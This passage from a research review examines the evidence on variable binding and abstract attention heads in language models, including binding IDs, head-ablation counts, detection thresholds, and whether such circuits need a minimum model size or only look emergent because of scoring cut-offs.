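A retrieval head can turn the role A into "sun" only if the model has already marked "sun" as the A item. This marking is a case of variable binding, which means keeping track of which pieces of information belong together.

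In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied binding with prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. To answer "Bangkok" when asked where Bob is, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives both members of each pair the same internal label, called a binding ID, so "Alice" and "France" share one label and "Bob" and "Thailand" share another.

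They represent this as a sum of two vectors:

vector at a token = vector for its content + vector for its binding ID

To estimate the difference between the two labels, the researchers averaged the vectors for the first and second countries over 500 samples, then subtracted the first average from the second. The particular countries average out, which leaves the difference in labels. They did the same for the people, then added or subtracted these differences to swap the labels while the model was running. The table shows LLaMA 30B's accuracy, with answers judged against the original text.

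| Labels exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of labels made the model connect Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping both sets restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so the result depends on the particular directions. Changing the apparent positions of the names or countries made little difference, which suggests that the labels don't just record word order.

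The labels also worked across tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels in the capital-city task and replaced them with labels from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with labels from sentences about favourite foods and 71% with labels from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with 88% for labels from the capital-city task itself. With three people in the prompt, guessing would give 33%. The labels therefore seem fairly independent of content, as the roles in the three-stage circuit must be.

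They found binding IDs in every "sufficiently large" Pythia and LLaMA model, and the exchanges worked better as size increased. They write that "only the larger models exhibited binding IDs", but they show the comparison in a chart without naming the sizes that failed or giving a cutoff. The smallest LLaMA has about 7 billion parameters, so evidence about much smaller models can come only from Pythia.

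A low result on the task used for this comparison is hard to interpret, because a model that connects Bob with Thailand still gets the answer wrong if it hasn't learned that the capital is Bangkok. Small models learn fewer facts, so they could fail even if they have binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt's food task doesn't require such knowledge, but they used it only with LLaMA 30B. Running it on the Pythia models would show whether missing facts or missing binding IDs cause the failures.

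*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) extends the evidence for binding down to models with about 2 billion parameters, but finds a more complicated mechanism. It tested nine models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on ten binding tasks. In a list of statements such as "Ann loves pie", a model can find "pie" by the pair's position in the list, by the word's connection with "Ann", or by a direct pointer to "pie". Position works well for pairs at the beginning or end of the list but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models depend more on the other two methods.

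The question in an identity rule prompt has only two items, "sun" and "key", so a position-based method might be enough for retrieval. This could help explain why GPT-2 Small has significant retrieval heads at only 124 million parameters. Retrieval from such a short list may require a much simpler mechanism than the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found in larger models.

Their experiments also don't identify binding heads. They changed the vectors at whole token positions, in all layers, and only speculate that some attention heads compare the labels. Their position test relies on a way of encoding word order that GPT-2 doesn't use. Exchanging the labels doesn't depend on that encoding, so that test could be tried on all four GPT-2 models.

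## Absent below a size, or present but weak

A small model may fail a test for abstract heads for any of three reasons. It may be too small to form the heads. It may have them, but with effects too weak for the test to detect. Or it may do the same job by a different mechanism, perhaps in its MLPs, that the test doesn't cover.

The three explanations predict different results. If the model is too small to have the heads, they should appear at some larger size within its family and persist in larger models. If the signal is weak, all three stages of the circuit should be faint, and more examples or more prompt pairs should make them clearer. If the model uses a different mechanism, some stages can be strong while another is missing, and an intervention elsewhere in the model should change the answer.

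| Case | Too small | Weak signal | Different mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, few abstraction heads | Poor fit: the largest model does no better than the smallest | Poor fit: the later heads are strong | Good fit, but nobody has located the mechanism |
| Gemma-2 2B with one example | Ruled out: it passes with ten | Good fit | Poor fit: mostly the same heads lead |
| Pythia 70M, doubtful function vector heads | Good fit | Possible: low accuracy limits the score | Possible: token induction heads matter about as much |
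| Pythia-6.9B, fused concept and token heads | Poor fit: Llama-2-7b is slightly smaller and has separate heads | Possible | Good fit |

The evidence that symbolic heads require a minimum model size is weak. All four GPT-2 models fall short and all nine models from the other families pass, so results differ between families but not between smaller and larger models in the same family. No model has yet been found to lack concept induction heads. Small models can do some abstract work, since a 31-million-parameter model has successor heads and two-layer networks can learn templates, but these results don't show that small models would learn roles from ordinary text.

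### What else changed between GPT-2 and Gemma-2

Gemma-2 2B is only about 1.7 times as large as GPT-2 XL, and the two models differ in many other ways. The table compares GPT-2 XL with the smallest model tested from each of the other families.

| | GPT-2 XL | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2019 | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Training text, in tokens | roughly 10 billion, repeated | 2 trillion | up to 18 trillion | about 15 trillion |
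| Learned from a larger model's predictions | no | yes | no | no |
| Heads that share one set of keys and values | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Encoding of word order | one learned vector per position | rotary | rotary | rotary |

The figure for GPT-2 is an estimate. OpenAI used about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to by the end of 2017, which comes to 10 billion tokens at four bytes each. It did not report how many passes training made over this text. Gemma-2 2B's training set was roughly 200 times as large. Newer training sets also contain far more code, where the same layout recurs with different names. Training on code might teach a model to track roles, though nobody seems to have tested this.

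Learning from a larger model can't be necessary in general, because Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B have the full circuit without such training. It might still be what allows a model as small as Gemma-2 2B to have the circuit.

Of the models tested, the ones with the full circuit are exactly those that use grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share keys and values. These are the nine models from the three families other than GPT-2. In the four GPT-2 models, which lack the full circuit, every head computes its own keys and values.

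Size may also matter only because larger models usually learn to predict text better. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on different amounts of the same text. Models with the same pretraining loss (average error in predicting the next token) did equally well on 12 sets of test questions, whatever their size. If abstract heads follow the same rule, a small model with enough training should form them too.

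Du and colleagues measured abilities and did not examine attention heads. Their rule also holds only for models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer and architecture, so we can't apply it by comparing GPT-2's loss with Gemma's.

Testing two more models would separate some of these factors. Both have separate keys and values, as GPT-2 XL does, and neither learned from a larger model. Pythia 1.4B is almost the same size as GPT-2 XL but was trained on 300 billion tokens. OLMo-2 1B is smaller and was trained on about 4 trillion. If OLMo-2 1B had clear abstraction heads, neither size nor attention design could explain why GPT-2 XL has so few, and the training text would be the most likely explanation.

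### Concentrated and spread-out circuits

Attention design might affect how a model divides work among its heads. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In the first, a sentence mentions two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. In the second, the model repeats a pair of random tokens, and in the third, it recalls facts such as the capital of France. Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many had to be disabled before performance fell by 80%.

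| Model | Names | Repeated tokens | Facts known to the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that circuits in Qwen2.5 concentrate into "one or two heads", while those in Pythia spread over tens to hundreds. These figures support that conclusion for facts, but it is overstated for the other tasks. Two of the Qwen2.5 models need six removals for repeated tokens, and Pythia needs only two to five for names. The figure for facts in Qwen2.5 0.5B is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives eight removals but its table gives one.

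The counts for Qwen2.5 and Pythia are not quite comparable either. In Qwen2.5, Venkatesh's ablation removes keys and values shared by a group of heads, which disables the whole group. The 1.5-billion-parameter model has six heads per group, so six removals could disable up to 36 heads, more than the 22 for Pythia 1.4B.

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the same group of first-layer heads matters most for both names and facts. These heads may do something that all later layers depend on, in which case removing them would harm almost any task. The controls disabled heads in other layers, so they don't rule out this possibility.

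Some models may spread their circuits across more heads than others. This matters for small models because a test of single heads can miss a spread-out circuit. A head that shifts the model's preference by 2 logits when patched would pass the test easily. If 40 heads contributed equally to that shift, each would account for only 0.05 logits, and all 40 could fail. Patching them together would still shift the preference by about 2 logits, as long as their effects add up.

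GPT-2 has the same kind of attention as Pythia, so its abstraction stage could be spread out in this way. But attention design can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 XL has a symbolic induction head that scores 4.8, while the strongest one in Qwen2.5 72B, which shares keys and values between heads, scores about 0.8. Yang and colleagues also patched each head's own output rather than the shared keys and values, so the sharing that concentrates Venkatesh's results doesn't directly affect theirs.

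Venkatesh acknowledges that the comparison can't separate attention design from training. According to *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026), the architectures also differ in that Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel in each layer, while Qwen2.5 runs them one after the other and has a different type of MLP. A fair test would train matched models with and without shared keys and values.

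A single test can be misleading about whether a model has induction heads. Venkatesh concluded that Pythia 160M has no functional induction heads because it predicted the repeated token worse than chance. But the model's best head put 67% of its attention on the right position, and both Tigges and colleagues and Yin and Steinhardt had found token induction heads in the same model.

### How weak a head the test can detect

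Whether a weak symbolic head passes depends on the number of prompt pairs, the number of heads in the model and how much scores vary from pair to pair. A simplified calculation shows which of these matters most. Suppose that a head with no real effect has scores that average zero and have a standard deviation of s. Over n pairs, its average score then has a standard deviation of s/√n. If the heads vary independently and by the same amount, the threshold is approximately:

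threshold = z × s / √n

Here z is the number of standard deviations that the best head would exceed by chance only 5% of the time. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so each can have only about a 0.036% chance of exceeding it. For a normal distribution, z is then about 3.39. With 200 pairs, the threshold is 3.39 × s / 14.1, or 0.24s.

| Heads in the model | 200 pairs | 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 144 (GPT-2 Small) | 0.24s | 0.76s |
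| 208 (Gemma-2 2B) | 0.25s | 0.78s |
| 1,200 (GPT-2 XL) | 0.28s | 0.88s |
| 5,120 (Llama-3.1 70B) | 0.30s | 0.95s |

Losing valid pairs therefore raises the threshold much more than adding heads does. Going from 144 heads to 1,200 raises it by about a sixth, while going from 200 pairs to 20 more than triples it. A head whose true average equals the threshold will fail about half the time. To pass nine times out of ten in GPT-2 Small, a head needs a true average of about 0.33s with 200 pairs and just over 1.0s with 20.

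Small models are the most likely to lose pairs because they get more prompts wrong, and with very few pairs the test can't detect anything. Wessel had only four valid pairs for backward letter strings with two examples. Four pairs allow 16 combinations of swapped and unswapped scores, one of which leaves every score as it was. The real scores therefore come up in about 6% of shuffles, more than the permitted 5%, so no head could exceed the threshold on those four pairs alone, however strong its effect.

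Nobody has published how many pairs survived for GPT-2, but its scores on the separate rules give a rough upper limit on the scores the test could have missed. In both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, a head with a score of about 0.10 passed the test on ABA alone. That test used half the pairs, so its threshold was about 1.4 times the threshold for both rules together. If scores vary about as much on one rule as on the other, the combined threshold was at most about 0.07 (0.10/1.4).

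Such a head fails on the average of both rules because its score halves while the extra pairs lower the threshold by only about 30%.

So any single abstraction head with an average score above about 0.07 should have passed the test in either model. The best one in Gemma-2 2B scores 1.6, more than 20 times as much, in Yang and colleagues' version of the test. GPT-2 could still have many weaker heads that matter together, but the test is unlikely to have missed one strong head because of lost pairs.

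### GPT-2 compared with Gemma on one example

If GPT-2 has the same circuit as Gemma but with a weaker signal, it should resemble Gemma when Gemma has too few examples. The highest abstraction score in any GPT-2 model is 0.24, for the ABA rule in GPT-2 Medium with ten examples. Averaged over both rules, GPT-2 Medium scores 0.15, while Gemma-2 2B scores 0.50 with one example.

By this measure, Gemma's best abstraction head is more than three times as strong as GPT-2's, even though Gemma gets only 17% of ABA prompts right with one example. The comparison should favour GPT-2, because its patch covers ten positions and Gemma's covers only one. But logit gaps differ between models, so the raw scores aren't directly comparable.

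Dividing the abstraction score by the symbolic induction score from the same model removes any difference in scale that affects both.

| Model and prompt | Abstraction | Symbolic induction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, 10 examples | 0.15 | 4.4 | 3% |
| Gemma-2 2B, 1 example | 0.50 | 1.40 | 36% |
| Gemma-2 2B, 10 examples | 2.07 | 9.02 | 23% |

When Gemma is given one example, all its stages are weak. GPT-2 Medium's abstraction stage is also weak, but its symbolic induction is about three times as strong as Gemma's with one example, so GPT-2 Medium doesn't look like Gemma with too few examples.

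The ratio shows only that single heads at the tested positions supply very little information about roles, so GPT-2 may still have that information. GPT-2's scores, unlike Gemma's, may also include prompts it got wrong, but those prompts would have to weaken abstraction about ten times as much as they weaken symbolic induction to produce this difference.

### A different mechanism in small models

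A different mechanism would better explain GPT-2's scores, because the strong later heads could then respond to the rule without abstraction heads to supply the roles. That mechanism would have to work poorly, since GPT-2 does badly on the task.

Some evidence suggests that models in one family can organise a task differently at different sizes. When Venkatesh disabled all the heads in the first layer, accuracy on facts fell by 97% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 93% in the 7B model, but by only 36% in the 0.5B model. The smallest model depended most on a head in its fifth layer. On the names task, its most important heads were in the last layer, while those of the two larger models were in the first. All three models have the same general design, so a switch to shared keys and values can't explain the difference. But if the first-layer heads do general work, the difference may have little to do with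 names or facts in particular.

A single model can also appear to use different circuits for different questions. Pythia 6.9B needed 4 removals on the full set of facts it knew, but 93 on the easier facts that all three Pythia models knew. A search that uses one kind of prompt may therefore find only one of the ways a model does a task. This is a reason to repeat the symbolic test on GPT-2 with real words, which the model seems to handle better than random tokens.

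### One trained model per size

All these comparisons rely on one training run for each size, and another run might turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers from hundreds of random starts, then tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. Larger models succeeded more often, but some much smaller ones succeeded too.

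Zhao and colleagues distinguish the smallest size at which a model can learn a skill from the size at which most runs learn it. In their addition task, the smallest models to succeed had three layers when they varied depth and two heads per layer when they varied width, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. Researchers who train only one model per size can easily mistake the size at which most runs succeed for the smallest size at which any can.

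Similar groups appeared in a real language model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. Its last attention layer and output layer were reset in 80 different random ways, and each resulting copy was trained further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others reached at least 25%, the level of guessing. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around that level or higher.

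Chance is a less likely explanation for the lack of clear abstraction heads in four GPT-2 models than it would be for one. If half of all runs with GPT-2's training formed clear abstraction heads, there would be about a 6% chance that all four models would lack them. If only three in ten did, the chance would be 24%. These figures assume that size makes no difference and that the runs are independent, but they show that four failures don't establish that a model of this size can't have the heads. EleutherAI has released repeated runs of its Pythia models up to 410 million parameters, which would allow a direct check.

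### Whether the cut-off creates the threshold

A related debate concerns "emergent abilities", which small models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jump often comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If the whole answer must be correct, accuracy is:

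accuracy = p⁵

As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 3% to 59%. On a small test, 3% can easily look like zero, so the larger model seems to have an ability that the smaller one lacks.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The jump disappeared when they gave partial credit by counting how many changes would correct each answer. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities involved one of two all-or-nothing measures.

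The causal mediation score measures a shift in logits and can take any value, but Yang and colleagues base their conclusions on cut-offs. They count a head only if its score is significant, and they count a model as having the full circuit only if it has significant heads of all three kinds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the effect of such a cut-off with a score that grows smoothly with the logarithm of model size. A measure of whether that score exceeds a fixed value still jumps from 0 to 1. If small models lose many prompt pairs, the cut-off is also higher for them, which exaggerates the jump.

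This could turn a weak head into a missing one, but it doesn't explain the gap between GPT-2 XL and Gemma-2 2B. For size alone to explain it, abstraction scores would have to rise more than twentyfold while size rises by 1.7 times, which is faster than the fifth power of size. The scores would then have to stop rising, because Gemma-2 9B and 27B score lower than Gemma-2 2B. A smooth effect of size couldn't plausibly produce this pattern, but a difference between the two model families easily could.

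Schaeffer and colleagues' argument applies more strongly to concept induction and function vector heads, because their scores are differences in probability. Small models often give the right answer a low probability, so these heads can seem weaker there even if they change the logits as much as in larger models.

Other researchers have replied that graded measures don't remove every jump. In the models that Du and colleagues trained, scores on two sets of exam questions stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2. The probability of the right choice, a graded measure, began to improve at the same point. Zhao and colleagues' runs still fell into two groups when they measured loss instead of accuracy. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several graded measures in small models. The survey *Understanding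 AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all of the reported jumps, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect a change inside the model.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, think an ability is most convincingly emergent when a compact internal mechanism explains it, and that the shape of the curve is the wrong thing to argue about. They cite the work of Yang and colleagues as some of the first evidence of this kind. By that standard, whether accuracy rises suddenly or gradually would not show whether the larger model had gained the three-stage circuit or the smaller one already had it.

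For small models, it would help to publish every head's score with its margin of error, including heads that fail the significance test. Yang and colleagues' charts for GPT-2 show only the significant heads, so a head that just missed the threshold looks the same as one with no effect.
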